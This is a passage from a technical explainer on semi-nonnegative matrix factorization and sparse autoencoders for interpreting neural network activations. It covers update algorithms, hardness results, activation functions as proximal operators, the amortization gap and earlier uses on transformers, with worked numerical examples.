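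A set of atoms is irreducible if it generates all of d-dimensional space with nonnegative codes but no longer does so when any one atom is removed. Such a set has between d + 1 and 2d atoms, and the two constructions are at these extremes. *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (2026) restates a classical result that an irreducible set of exactly 2d atoms must consist of d pairs pointing in opposite directions. The split is therefore the only irreducible arrangement of that size, apart from the choice of directions and lengths.

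### Dictionaries with thousands of latents

In d dimensions, d + 1 suitable atoms can reconstruct any activation exactly with nonnegative codes. A one-layer ReLU encoder can compute such codes if the activations are bounded. Suppose no coordinate of any activation x falls below −t, and the atoms are the d standard basis vectors and (−1, …, −1). The encoder adds t to every coordinate of x and sets the last latent to t, so the code is (x₁ + t, …, x_d + t, t). The reconstruction is exact, but nearly every latent is active on nearly every input, and we learn nothing from the latents that we couldn't already learn from the neurons.

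Larger dictionaries don't need carefully arranged atoms. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) explains that Wendel's formula also gives the probability that nonnegative combinations of random vectors fail to cover the whole space. Simon and colleagues typically trained SAEs with 8,192 latents. For that many random atoms in 768 dimensions, the probability of failure equals the probability of getting fewer than 768 heads in 8,191 fair coin flips, which is negligible.

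Latents that never fire, however, contribute no atoms. With nonnegative codes, atoms generate the whole space only if every direction has a positive inner product with at least one of them. Mondal, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *The geometry and classification of positive frames* that a dictionary can lose any s atoms and still generate the space exactly when every direction has a positive inner product with at least s + 1 atoms. Simon and colleagues found that when the mean activation is large, the latents whose encoder weights point away from it are dead from the start of training. If each atom starts out parallel to its encoder weights, their atoms are the ones that could move a reconstruction from b against the direction of the mean. Centering the activations reduced the share of latents dead at initialization from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

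With enough live latents, then, nonnegativity rules out reconstructions only when combined with sparsity. A signed k-sparse code chooses k atoms and a sign for each, so every choice of k atoms gives 2ᵏ cones, and a nonnegative code can use only one of them. For k = 1, the signed code can reach a whole line through b, while the nonnegative code can reach only a single ray. Adding the negative of every atom restores the missing cones without raising k, so a nonnegative code needs at most twice as many atoms as a signed code with the same sparsity. Only atoms whose coefficients take both signs across the data need both versions, and whether trained SAEs learn such opposite pairs is an empirical question.

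## Algorithms for semi-NMF and how hard the problem is

To find a good fit with fewer atoms than an exact fit needs, we minimize ‖X − DZ‖² subject to Z ≥ 0, taking b = 0 for now. This error is not convex in D and Z together, but it is convex in each when the other is fixed, so most algorithms alternate between updating D and updating Z.

With Z fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best dictionary, D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹. With D fixed, we solve a separate nonnegative least squares problem for each activation x, minimizing ‖x − Dz‖² over z ≥ 0. This problem is convex too, but it has no closed-form solution because solving it also requires finding which entries of z are zero. The main algorithms differ in how they handle this second step.

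### Two ways to update the codes

Ding and colleagues multiply every code entry by a positive factor:

Z ← Z ⊙ √( [(DᵀX)₊ + (DᵀD)₋Z] / [(DᵀX)₋ + (DᵀD)₊Z] ).

Here ⊙, the division and the root act entry by entry, A₊ = max(A, 0) and A₋ = max(−A, 0). The denominator minus the numerator equals DᵀDZ − DᵀX, which is half the gradient of the error with respect to Z. An entry therefore grows when raising it would lower the error, and shrinks when raising it would increase the error. The square root comes from the proof that the update never increases the error. Ding and colleagues construct an upper bound that equals the error at the current Z and treats each entry separately. At the minimum of this bound, the squared ratio of each new entry to the old one equals the fraction under the root.

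The original rule splits DᵀD by sign and then multiplies by Z. Gillis and Kumar restate it with the split after the multiplication, and that version can increase the error. For example, if the atoms are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), the code (1.01, 1) reconstructs the activation (1, 1) with squared error 0.98. The original rule lowers the error to 0.17, but the restated rule raises it to 83.8 because two terms nearly cancel and leave a denominator of 0.01. Shafran and colleagues use the original order in their work on language models.

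Gillis and Kumar themselves use coordinate descent, which updates one latent at a time:

row i of Z ← max(0, dᵢᵀRᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖²),

where Rᵢ is X minus the contributions of all the other latents. This is the exact optimum for that row while everything else stays fixed.

The four activations from the first worked example, (2, −1), (−1, 2), (3, 0) and (0, 3), are enough to run one iteration by hand. Ding and colleagues start from k-means, adding 0.2 to every entry of the indicator matrix. The clusters here are {(2, −1), (3, 0)} and {(−1, 2), (0, 3)}, and adding 0.5 instead gives rounder numbers:

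```
Z = [ 1.5  0.5  1.5  0.5 ]     XZᵀ = [ 7  1 ]     ZZᵀ = [ 5  3 ]
    [ 0.5  1.5  0.5  1.5 ]           [ 1  7 ]           [ 3  5 ]
```

Least squares gives the atoms (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which happen to be the original ones. The reconstructions are still the cluster means, so the squared error is 2. For the code update we need

```
DᵀD = [  5  -4 ]     DᵀX = [  5  -4   6  -3 ]
      [ -4   5 ]           [ -4   5  -3   6 ]
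```

For the first activation, the multiplicative rule gives 1.5·√((5 + 4·0.5)/(5·1.5)) ≈ 1.449 for the first latent and 0.5·√((4·1.5)/(4 + 5·0.5)) ≈ 0.480 for the second. Coordinate descent gives (5 + 4·0.5)/5 = 1.4 for the first latent and then, using this new value, (−4 + 4·1.4)/5 = 0.32 for the second.

| Code update | Code of (2, −1) | Code of (3, 0) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
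| None yet | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| Multiplicative | (1.449, 0.480) | (1.549, 0.522) | 1.74 |
| Coordinate descent, one pass | (1.4, 0.32) | (1.6, 0.68) | 1.15 |
| Exact nonnegative least squares | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The first two updates use the same large matrix products, DᵀX and DᵀDZ, so they require about the same amount of computation per iteration. Gillis and Kumar report that coordinate descent converges significantly faster.

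### Locked zeros and convergence

A multiplicative update cannot change a zero, so Ding and colleagues add a constant to the k-means indicators. Without this constant, every code in the example would keep exactly one nonzero entry, and the algorithm could only cluster the activations along rays. Its error could not fall below 1.35, although an exact factorization exists. Coordinate descent can make zero entries positive. From the same start, its first pass gives the activation (3, 0) a coefficient of 0.21 on the second latent.

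Zeros can also appear during a run. If an atom has no positive inner product with an activation and no negative inner product with any atom active on that activation, the numerator is zero and the update sets the coefficient to zero in one step. The coefficient then stays at zero, even if the dictionary later changes so that a positive value would reduce the error.

Ding and colleagues prove that the error never increases and that, at any limit, each code entry is zero or has a zero gradient. They describe this as satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. But the KKT conditions also require the gradient to be nonnegative wherever a code entry is zero, because if the gradient were negative, raising that entry would reduce the error. A locked zero can have a negative gradient and so violate the conditions.

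Coordinate descent has a stronger guarantee. Gillis and Kumar show that it converges to a stationary point, where all the first-order conditions hold, provided that D and Z keep full rank. But a stationary point may not be the best solution, so the result can still depend on the initialization.

### Starting from the SVD

In many cases, Gillis and Kumar's algorithm needs no search. It starts from the truncated SVD, which gives the best rank-m approximation AB with signed codes B. Suppose the nonzero columns of AB lie strictly inside one half-space, the condition under which m atoms suffice. Then some combination of the rows of B is positive for every nonzero column, and a linear program can find one. Adding a large enough multiple of this positive row to each row of B removes all the negative entries, and a matching change to A keeps the product the same. The result is a global optimum because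 it has the same error as the truncated SVD, and no product with m atoms can do better.

The resulting factorization may not be interpretable. In the worked example, the signed codes from the SVD are proportional to (−3, 3, −3, 3) and (1, 1, 3, 3). The second row is already positive, and adding three times that row to the first gives (0, 6, 6, 12). Up to scale and order, the two rows are now the sheared codes Z′ from the first section, not the sparser original codes. Gillis and Kumar note that their construction usually leaves only one zero per row. The positive row is not unique, so different linear-programming solvers usually return different solutions.

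When no half-space exists, the algorithm looks for the smallest constant that creates one when added to every entry of B. It then applies the same construction and uses the result to initialize coordinate descent.

To compare starting points, Gillis and Kumar generated 500 matrices per setting, each with 100 rows and 200 columns, and fitted them with 20 or 80 atoms. They also used three real datasets. They measured the percentage by which the error ‖X − DZ‖ exceeded that of the SVD with the same number of atoms. Some of their results after 100 iterations of coordinate descent are below. For the real data, the random and k-means columns are averages over ten starts.

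| Data | Atoms | Random | k-means | SVD-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, inside a half-space | 80 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Face images | 49 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Ionosphere radar data | 3 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Ionosphere radar data | 10 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0 |

The synthetic matrices in the first row had rank 90, so the algorithms had to approximate them. The SVD-based start did well even when Gillis and Kumar added heavy noise, because the approximations still lay in a half-space. On pure Gaussian noise, the approximations never lay in a half-space, and the SVD-based start was slightly worse than random or k-means starts when there were 20 atoms, but better when there were 80. A simpler start, built from the r + 1 construction, was usually worse than a random one despite its guaranteed error bound.

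On language-model activations, the initialization seems to affect speed more than quality. Shafran and colleagues needed on average 1,484 iterations of multiplicative updates from k-means, 2,474 from a different SVD-based initialization and 3,325 from random values, though the counts varied widely between layers. The latents from all three initializations scored about equally well at detecting concepts and steering the model.

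### Exact factorization is easy, approximation is hard

An exact semi-NMF with the fewest possible atoms can be found in polynomial time by computing the rank r, checking the half-space condition with a linear program, and using the corresponding construction with r or r + 1 atoms. With fewer atoms, finding the best approximation is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Gillis and Kumar prove this for a single atom.

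With one atom d and a row of codes zᵀ scaled to unit length, the best atom is d = Xz and the squared error is

‖X‖² − zᵀXᵀXz.

The task is therefore to maximize zᵀXᵀXz over unit vectors z with no negative entries. Without the sign constraint, the solution would be the leading eigenvector of XᵀX. The constraint means that an atom can help reconstruct only activations that have a positive inner product with it, and the algorithm has to choose which activations those are.

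The proof of hardness uses copositive matrices. A symmetric matrix C is copositive if zᵀCz ≥ 0 for every z ≥ 0, and Murty and Kabadi showed in 1987 that checking this is computationally intractable (co-NP-complete). Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of C. The matrix λI − C then has no negative eigenvalues, so it equals XᵀX for some X, and every unit vector z satisfies

zᵀXᵀXz = λ − zᵀCz.

Hence C is copositive exactly when the best one-atom semi-NMF of X has a squared error of at least ‖X‖² − λ. An algorithm that always found the best semi-NMF could therefore also check copositivity.

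For example, let C have ones on the diagonal and 2 in the other two positions, so that λ = 3. One suitable X is the single row (√2, −√2). One atom can fit only one of the two entries, so the error is 2. This exceeds ‖X‖² − λ = 1, so C is copositive. Changing the 2s to −2s gives X = (√2, √2), which one atom fits perfectly. The error is then 0, below the threshold of 1, so this C is not copositive.

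Hardness here means worst-case hardness. For nonnegative data, a factorization with a single atom is easy to compute with the SVD. The same is true of ordinary NMF, but finding its factors is NP-hard in general.

### When no best solution exists

Some semi-NMF problems have no optimum to find. The earlier example with columns (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) is one, because two atoms can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero but never to it. Written out, the factors are

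```
D = [ 1  -1 ]     Z = [ 1  0  1/(2δ) ]     DZ = [ 1  -1  0 ]
    [ δ   δ ]         [ 0  1  1/(2δ) ]          [ δ   δ  1 ]
```

The Z printed in Gillis and Kumar has a sign error in its second column, which is (−1, 0) instead of (0, 1). As printed, Z violates the nonnegativity constraint and does not give the stated product. As δ approaches zero, the atoms approach (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are linearly dependent, so the full-rank condition that the convergence guarantee requires also fails. An algorithm would keep increasing the last code until it reached its iteration limit.

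Gillis and Kumar consider such cases unlikely in practice, since they arise only when the ideal cone would be an entire half-space. An L1 penalty with unit-length atoms rules them out, because large codes then incur a large penalty. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their activations are, so it does not rule these cases out when k ≥ 2 and the codes are chosen freely.

### The 2025 analytic solution

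A counterexample has already shown that Lu's claim to find the global optimum for data of mixed sign is wrong, and the claim also conflicts with the hardness result. The method consists of an SVD and a search over pairs of points, which both take polynomial time, so if it worked for all data, P would equal NP.

The gap is in the step from signed to nonnegative codes. Lu's optimality theorem covers the best low-rank approximation without sign constraints, and the paper then asserts that this approximation has nonnegative codes. On the one-dimensional data 1 and −1, Lu's algorithm returns an atom of length 2.02 with codes 0.495 and −0.495, and the second code violates the nonnegativity constraint.

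The claimed error is attainable if the low-rank approximation lies in a half-space, as it usually does for nonnegative data. Gillis and Kumar had already solved that case in 2014. All of Lu's experiments use nonnegative data, and the comparison with iterative semi-NMF is not informative. With seven atoms on a wine dataset, the iterative method has an error of 69.6 and NMF has an error of 9.6. Every NMF is also a semi-NMF, so the iterative run must have stopped far from the optimum.

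A free bias would also make the claim true. Any reconstruction DZ + b lies in a flat of dimension m, so its error cannot be lower than that of PCA with m components. To match PCA, one can project the data onto the PCA flat and place b on that flat, far enough outside the data that all the projected points lie on one side of a hyperplane through b. Then m atoms with nonnegative codes can reproduce the projected points exactly. For the data 1 and −1, the bias −1 and the atom 2 give an exact fit with codes 1 and 0. So the hardness result does not apply to semi-NMF with a free bias and no sparsity requirement, although the codes may again be dense.

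### Training an SAE instead

SAEs have a free bias and usually more atoms than dimensions, so low reconstruction error alone is easy to achieve. The problem is hard because the codes must be sparse and a one-layer encoder must compute them.

SAEs are also trained at a much larger scale. The semi-NMF algorithms above store a code for every activation and go through the whole dataset in each iteration, which is very fast for small problems. In *Probabilistic Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization via Maximum-Likelihood and Variational Inference*, Liu, Shao and Ma report that the multiplicative algorithm takes under 0.1 seconds on matrices with at most 200 rows and columns and five latents. Shafran and colleagues used 200 sentences and 100 to 400 latents. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained an SAE with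 131,072 latents on about 123 million activations of dimension 4,096. A dense Z for this dataset would occupy about 64 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The SAE replaces Z with an encoder and has about 1.1 billion weights in total. Barez and colleagues note that systematic comparisons between semi-NMF and SAEs at large scale are still scarce.

SAE training has weaker guarantees. Each step of stochastic gradient descent uses a small batch, so it may increase the error on the full dataset. JumpReLU and TopK are also discontinuous, so the standard convergence results for smooth functions don't apply.

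Tang and colleagues analyze a simplified SAE without biases, on activations that almost always contain a single feature. When the features each latent responds to are fixed, the loss is convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder and vice versa, much as in semi-NMF. They prove that there are many poor solutions that can't be improved by changing only the encoder or only the decoder. For example, if the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), one latent may respond equally to both and reconstruct each as (½, ½), while a second latent is dead, meaning it never activates. The loss is then 1, although two working latents could reduce it to 0.

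A dead ReLU latent resembles a locked zero because it receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, but it is lost for the entire dataset, while a locked zero affects one latent on one activation. The remedies are also similar. Adding a constant to the k-means start prevents locking, and reinitializing dead latents during training lowered the final loss in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimize the SAE loss when they are extremely sparse, there are enough latents, and no two feature directions have a positive inner product. The last condition is restrictive, since at most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy it. The proof also does not establish whether training finds the minimum. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question with an algorithm that adjusts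 the encoder biases to control how often each latent activates. It proves that the algorithm recovers all the features if the activations are sparse nonnegative combinations of them that follow the paper's statistical model. The proof covers a simplified version of the method the paper applies to language models.

For ordinary SAE training, the evidence is empirical. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that two runs can both reconstruct well and still learn different latents, but that they agree more reliably when trained on more activations. At least some of the disagreement therefore comes from limited data or training rather than from several equally good solutions.

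## SAE activation functions as proximal operators

Semi-NMF searches for the best code for each activation, while an SAE computes a code in one pass. But ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each compute the exact solution to a small optimization problem, and the whole encoder has the same form as the first step of a standard algorithm for finding sparse codes.

The small problem is the one that defines a proximal operator. For a penalty r, the operator sends a vector u to

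prox_r(u) = the v that minimizes ½‖v − u‖² + r(v).

If r is zero on some set and infinite outside it, the operator is a projection onto that set, returning the nearest point. An infinite penalty on negative entries imposes the constraint z ≥ 0 in this way.

### Three penalties

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proves that three sparsity penalties, each combined with the constraint z ≥ 0, yield the three activation functions. The L1 and L0 penalties are sums over latents, so we can solve for each latent separately.

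With an L1 penalty, we minimize ½(z − u)² + λz over z ≥ 0. The derivative, z − u + λ, is zero at z = u − λ. If u − λ is negative, the minimum is at z = 0. The proximal operator is therefore max(u − λ, 0), a ReLU shifted by λ.

An L0 penalty adds λ to the objective for each nonzero entry, whatever its size. For positive u, the best nonzero z is u itself, which gives an objective of λ, while z = 0 gives u²/2. The operator therefore keeps a positive u when u²/2 ≥ λ, which makes it JumpReLU with threshold θ = √(2λ).

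For TopK there is no penalty, but only nonnegative codes with at most k nonzero entries are allowed. Negative entries must become zero, and zeroing a positive entry u adds u²/2 to the proximal objective. Keeping the k largest positive entries therefore minimizes the objective, which gives TopK with the extra ReLU.

For u = (2.0, 0.6, −1.5), with λ = 0.5 and k = 1, the results are:

| Penalty, with z ≥ 0 | Operator | Result |
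|---|---|---|
| L1 | ReLU(u − 0.5) | (1.5, 0.1, 0) |
| L0 | JumpReLU with θ = 1 | (2.0, 0, 0) |
| At most one nonzero entry | TopK with k = 1 | (2.0, 0, 0) |

All three functions set −1.5 to zero, although its absolute value is larger than 0.6. (Zhu and colleagues propose AbsTopK, which drops the sign constraint and selects entries by absolute value.) JumpReLU and TopK give the same output for this u, but if we divide u by four, JumpReLU returns zero everywhere and TopK still keeps the first entry, now 0.5.

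Only ReLU changes the entries it keeps. Returning 1.5 for the first entry gives an objective of ½(0.5)² + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.875, while leaving it at 2.0 would give 1.0, so the underestimate is optimal under an L1 penalty. Rescaling the whole code by a single factor cannot undo this effect, called shrinkage, because every active entry loses the same amount, so the first entry would need a factor of 4/3 and the second a factor of 6. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes this conflict between sparsity and the size of the codes as the motivation for the newer types of SAE.

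Zhu and colleagues explain the advantage of JumpReLU and TopK by treating the plain ReLU as the limit λ → 0, where the penalty no longer encourages sparsity. But as they note in their proof, a trained ReLU encoder's bias can take the place of −λ, so shrinkage seems the better explanation.

### The encoder as one step

For a fixed dictionary and bias, sparse coding means minimizing ½‖x − b − Dz‖² + λR(z), where R is one of the penalties above. (The factor ½ only changes the scale of λ.) The proximal gradient method moves z downhill on the reconstruction error by a step of size μ and then applies the proximal operator:

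z ← prox_{μλR}(z + μDᵀ(x − b − Dz)).

Starting from z = 0 with μ = 1, the first update is

z = prox_{λR}(Dᵀ(x − b)).

This is an SAE encoder with W = Dᵀ and the activation function corresponding to R. With the L1 penalty, the shift by λ becomes the encoder bias c.

If the atoms are orthonormal, this single step solves the coding problem exactly. Then DᵀD = I, and the squared reconstruction error equals ‖Dᵀ(x − b) − z‖² plus a constant, so the coding problem is the one that defines the proximal operator.

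When atoms overlap, the pre-activations contain an error. If x − b = Dz* for some code z*, then

Dᵀ(x − b) = z* + (DᵀD − I)z*.

The second term is interference. For unit-length atoms, it adds to each latent the coefficients of the other active latents, weighted by the inner products of their atoms with its own. With μ = 1, later steps subtract an estimate of this interference, (DᵀD − I)z, but the first step subtracts nothing because it starts from z = 0.

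In a two-latent example, the unit-length atoms are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with inner product 0.6. The activation is (2, 0), b = 0, and the L1 penalty is λ = 0.5. The pre-activations are (2, 1.2), and the first step gives the code (1.5, 0.7). The second latent is active even though the activation lies along the first atom. The second step gives (1.08, 0), and the fifth reaches the optimum, (1.5, 0). TopK with k = 1 reaches the optimal code under its own constraint, (2, 0), in the first step, because the largest pre-activation identifies the nearest ray.

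A step size of 1 can also overshoot badly when the dictionary is overcomplete. The method cannot increase the objective if μ is at most 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DDᵀ. With unit-length atoms, the d eigenvalues of DDᵀ sum to m, so L is at least m/d and 1/L is at most d/m, which is about 0.09 for 8,192 latents in 768 dimensions. For example, suppose three latents in one dimension all have the atom 1 and λ is negligible. A step of 1 then gives the activation 1 the code (1, 1, 1), whose reconstruction is 3. The squared error is 4, compared with 1 for the zero code.

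A smaller first step scales down the ReLU and TopK codes without changing which latents are active. For JumpReLU, it also changes which latents are active, because the pre-activations Dᵀ(x − b) must exceed √(2λ/μ) instead of √(2λ).

### Where an SAE departs from sparse semi-NMF

An SAE doesn't have to use the weights from the proximal step. Some versions, such as that of Chen and colleagues, share weights between encoder and decoder, but most train W separately from D. If the atoms are linearly independent, a free W can remove the interference, since some W satisfies WD = I. In the two-atom example, this W has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and the encoder maps (2, 0) to (2, 0) without any shift. No such W exists for an overcomplete dictionary.

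The main differences from semi-NMF with a sparsity penalty are:

| | Sparse semi-NMF | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How it computes a code | Optimization using D | One pass through a separately trained W |
| Price of an active latent | The same λ for all | A learned bias or threshold for each latent, besides the λ in the training loss |
| Possible codes | Any nonnegative code | Only those the encoder can produce |
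| Rule for new activations | The same as in training | Usually the same, but not for BatchTopK |

The second row means that the encoder's penalty can differ from the one in the training loss. A JumpReLU latent with threshold θⱼ behaves as if the penalty for being active were θⱼ²/2, whatever λ is. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) expresses the restriction in the third row as a two-level problem. The outer level is ordinary sparse dictionary learning, and the inner level requires each code to be the encoder's output for that activation.

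BatchTopK applies the sparsity limit to a whole batch. With n activations in the batch, it keeps the n × k largest entries among all their pre-activations, so some activations can use more than k latents and others fewer. If k = 1 and a batch has two activations with pre-activations (2.0, 1.4) and (0.6, 0.3), TopK keeps 2.0 and 0.6, while BatchTopK keeps 2.0 and 1.4 and gives the second activation no latents.

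With BatchTopK, an activation's code depends on the other activations in its batch. To avoid this after training, Bussmann and colleagues average the smallest positive entry kept in each of several batches and use the result as a single JumpReLU threshold θ for all latents. In proximal terms, this replaces the limit on the number of active latents used in training with a penalty of θ²/2 per active latent. In their tests, the number of active latents per activation ranged from one to more than 80. BatchTopK reconstructed activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did with the same average number of active latents.

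### The amortization gap

Amortized inference uses one trained function to compute codes for all inputs instead of optimizing each code separately. The amortization gap is the loss in quality this causes compared with the best sparse codes. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

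*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an SAE encoder cannot do this for an overcomplete dictionary if two or more latents can be active together, even when an iterative method could recover every code. The proof compares codes that have one active latent with codes that have two, and it is short when the codes are nonnegative.

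Without biases, the pre-activations for a code z are Gz, where G = WD. If only latent i is active, with value 1, correct recovery requires Gᵢᵢ = 1. If latents i and j both have value 1, it requires Gᵢᵢ + Gᵢⱼ = 1, so Gᵢⱼ = 0. Since this applies to every pair, G must be the m-by-m identity matrix, which has rank m. But G is the product of an m-by-d and a d-by-m matrix, so its rank is at most d, which is smaller than m.

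Even with biases, the same comparison forces G to be diagonal. Because G has low rank, at least one diagonal entry is zero, and the corresponding latent has the same pre-activation whatever the input. The argument also applies to JumpReLU and TopK, because they too leave active pre-activations unchanged.

The smallest example of this failure has three unit-length atoms in the plane, 120 degrees apart. Each pair of neighboring atoms spans one of three wedges that together cover the plane, so any activation has exactly one nonnegative code with at most two active latents. With W = Dᵀ and a ReLU, the encoder recovers the code (1, 0, 0) correctly. For the code (1, 1, 0), the pre-activations are (½, ½, −1), so the encoder returns (½, ½, 0), half of the correct values. Doubling W would fix this, but the encoder would then return (2, 0, 0) for the code (1, 0, 0).

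The theorem is about exact recovery of every possible code. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier proofs that shallow autoencoders recover most codes drawn from suitable random distributions. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how large the gap is on typical data.

They measured it first on synthetic data with 16 latents, 8 dimensions and 3 active latents at a time. Their score is the average correlation between the true latents and the model's matched latents. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. When each method also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding by iterative optimization scored over 10% higher than the SAE. This second comparison may overstate the gap, because the nonzero coefficients were drawn from a normal distribution,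 so about half were negative, and a ReLU encoder cannot produce negative codes.

On GPT-2 Small, O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms. An encoder with one hidden layer had a lower normalized error than the SAE (0.055 against 0.061) with fewer active latents (31 against 36). Its latents were also easier to explain. When one language model wrote an explanation of a latent and another used it to predict where the latent would be active, the median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83. The SAE and iterative sparse coding both scored about 0.6, and O'Neill and colleagues attribute the sparse coding score to poor tuning.

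Keeping a trained SAE's dictionary and optimizing only the codes can help close the gap. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on compressed dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one atom at a time to each code. With the most compressed dictionaries, which store 293 times fewer learned values than a dense SAE, the fraction of the language model's performance that survives reconstruction rose by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. But the optimization processed only 13,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.8 million for the encoder.

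Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found no meaningful improvement from the same replacement when they measured recovery of the true latents. Their synthetic coefficients were nonnegative, which removes the earlier problem with signs. They used FISTA, an accelerated proximal gradient method. With the true dictionary, its codes had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true codes for up to 10,000 latents. With an SAE's dictionary, it did little better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

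These results are compatible, since better codes can improve reconstruction without making the atoms correct. The encoder may still be partly responsible for the bad atoms, because an SAE learns its dictionary from the codes its encoder produces, and systematic errors in those codes can distort the atoms. Optimizing the codes after training can't undo this distortion. In a test with 100 latents, of which 10 were active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues alternated between FISTA and dictionary updates, and the correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the sample grew to 1,000 activations. SAEs did not reach the same level with more data.

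With 5,000 latents, the alternating method also failed to find the true atoms. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, simple text classifiers trained on its codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for TopK codes and 95.6% for the raw activations. The advantage over the SAE was consistent, but classifier accuracy doesn't measure whether the latents match the network's features. Nelson and colleagues use an intermediate option, an encoder with several proximal steps.

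### The geometry each function assumes

The activation function also determines the shape of a latent's receptive field, which is Hindupur and colleagues' term for the region where the latent can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when its pre-activation exceeds a fixed value, so its receptive field is a half-space. A TopK latent is selected only when its pre-activation is among the k largest. Without encoder biases, its receptive field is a union of pyramids that extend outward from b, and whether it is selected depends on the direction of x − b but not on its length.

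In the example with three atoms, the correct code uses the first latent throughout a wedge of 240 degrees, but a half-plane covers only 180. TopK with k = 2 selects the correct pair of latents everywhere, but their values are still wrong. For the code (0.2, 1, 0), the selected pre-activations are −0.3 and 0.9, and the extra ReLU then sets the first latent to zero.

Hindupur and colleagues study when a single latent can be active for one concept and no other. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this requires a hyperplane that separates the concept from all the others. For TopK, it requires concepts that differ in direction, and because k is fixed, TopK suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

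One experiment tested the separation requirement on six clusters in the plane, spaced 60 degrees apart and alternately at distance 1 and 3 from the origin. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains an outer one. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on the outer clusters but at most 0.5 on the inner ones. TopK did only moderately well on both, although the clusters all lie in different directions. This was not a fair test of separation by angle, because k was at least 4 and two latents are enough to describe a direction in the plane.

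The other experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each varying along between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions along which the cluster varied. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters. BatchTopK, which Hindupur and colleagues did not test, can also vary the number of latents it uses.

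These experiments show that a concept can be clearly present in the data and still have no latent of its own, and that changing the activation function can change which concepts get one. Each concept in the experiments is a cluster, and each activation belongs to only one cluster. In the sparse-sum model, features are directions, and several can occur in the same activation. The results therefore don't show that ReLU SAEs fail when activations are sparse sums.

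Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE, called SpaDE, for clusters of this kind. It compares the activation's distances to a set of learned points and projects the result onto the codes that are nonnegative and sum to 1. SpaDE matched both the inner and the outer cluster perfectly. Its reconstructions are weighted averages of the atoms, so they fill a bounded region instead of a cone. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes SpaDE as treating concepts as points instead of directions. Its latents also can't be rescaled freely, because multiplying one row of Z by a positive number would generally stop the codes from summing to 1.

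## Semi-NMF fitted directly to network activations

Semi-NMF has no encoder. It fits D and Z jointly to a fixed set of n activations, with one column of Z per activation. Researchers have applied it to neural networks in this form, usually with tens or hundreds of latents, whereas an SAE would have thousands.

### Codes without an encoder

Every coefficient in Z belongs to a known input. To see what a latent responds to, we can sort its row and look at the tokens with the largest values. Shafran and colleagues count it as a fundamental advantage over SAEs that Z also records which tokens contributed to each atom, but that record is indirect. The least-squares dictionary, D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹, makes each atom a weighted sum of the activations, with weights that depend only on Z. For the first atom of the first worked example, the sum is

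d₁ = 0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.4x₃ − 0.1x₄ = (2, −1).

The first and fourth activations both have a coefficient of 1 on this latent, but the fourth has a negative weight in the sum because it contains more of the other atom. The second has a coefficient of 0 but still affects the sum. A large coefficient therefore means that an input uses the atom, but it doesn't measure how much the input influenced the atom.

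A new activation has no column in Z, so we compute its code by solving a nonnegative least squares problem with D held fixed. For example, with the same two atoms, (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the activation (1, −2) has the signed code (0, −1). A ReLU encoder with W = D⁻¹ would set the negative entry to zero and return (0, 0), with a squared error of 5. Nonnegative least squares also adjusts the first coefficient to compensate for the missing second one, returning (0.8, 0) with a squared error of 1.8. The solution is unique when the atoms are linearly independent, as they usually are in a small dictionary.

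### Earlier uses on transformers

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. Barez and colleagues describe it as factorizing the hidden states of the language model BERT into nonnegative codes and atoms whose entries can have either sign. The paper used the results mainly to study linguistic patterns.

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, applied semi-NMF to a model that writes captions for images. They fitted a separate dictionary of 20 atoms for each word of interest, such as "dog". The data were residual-stream activations from the point where the model was about to produce that word, one for each image. Their objective is the sparse semi-NMF of the previous section,

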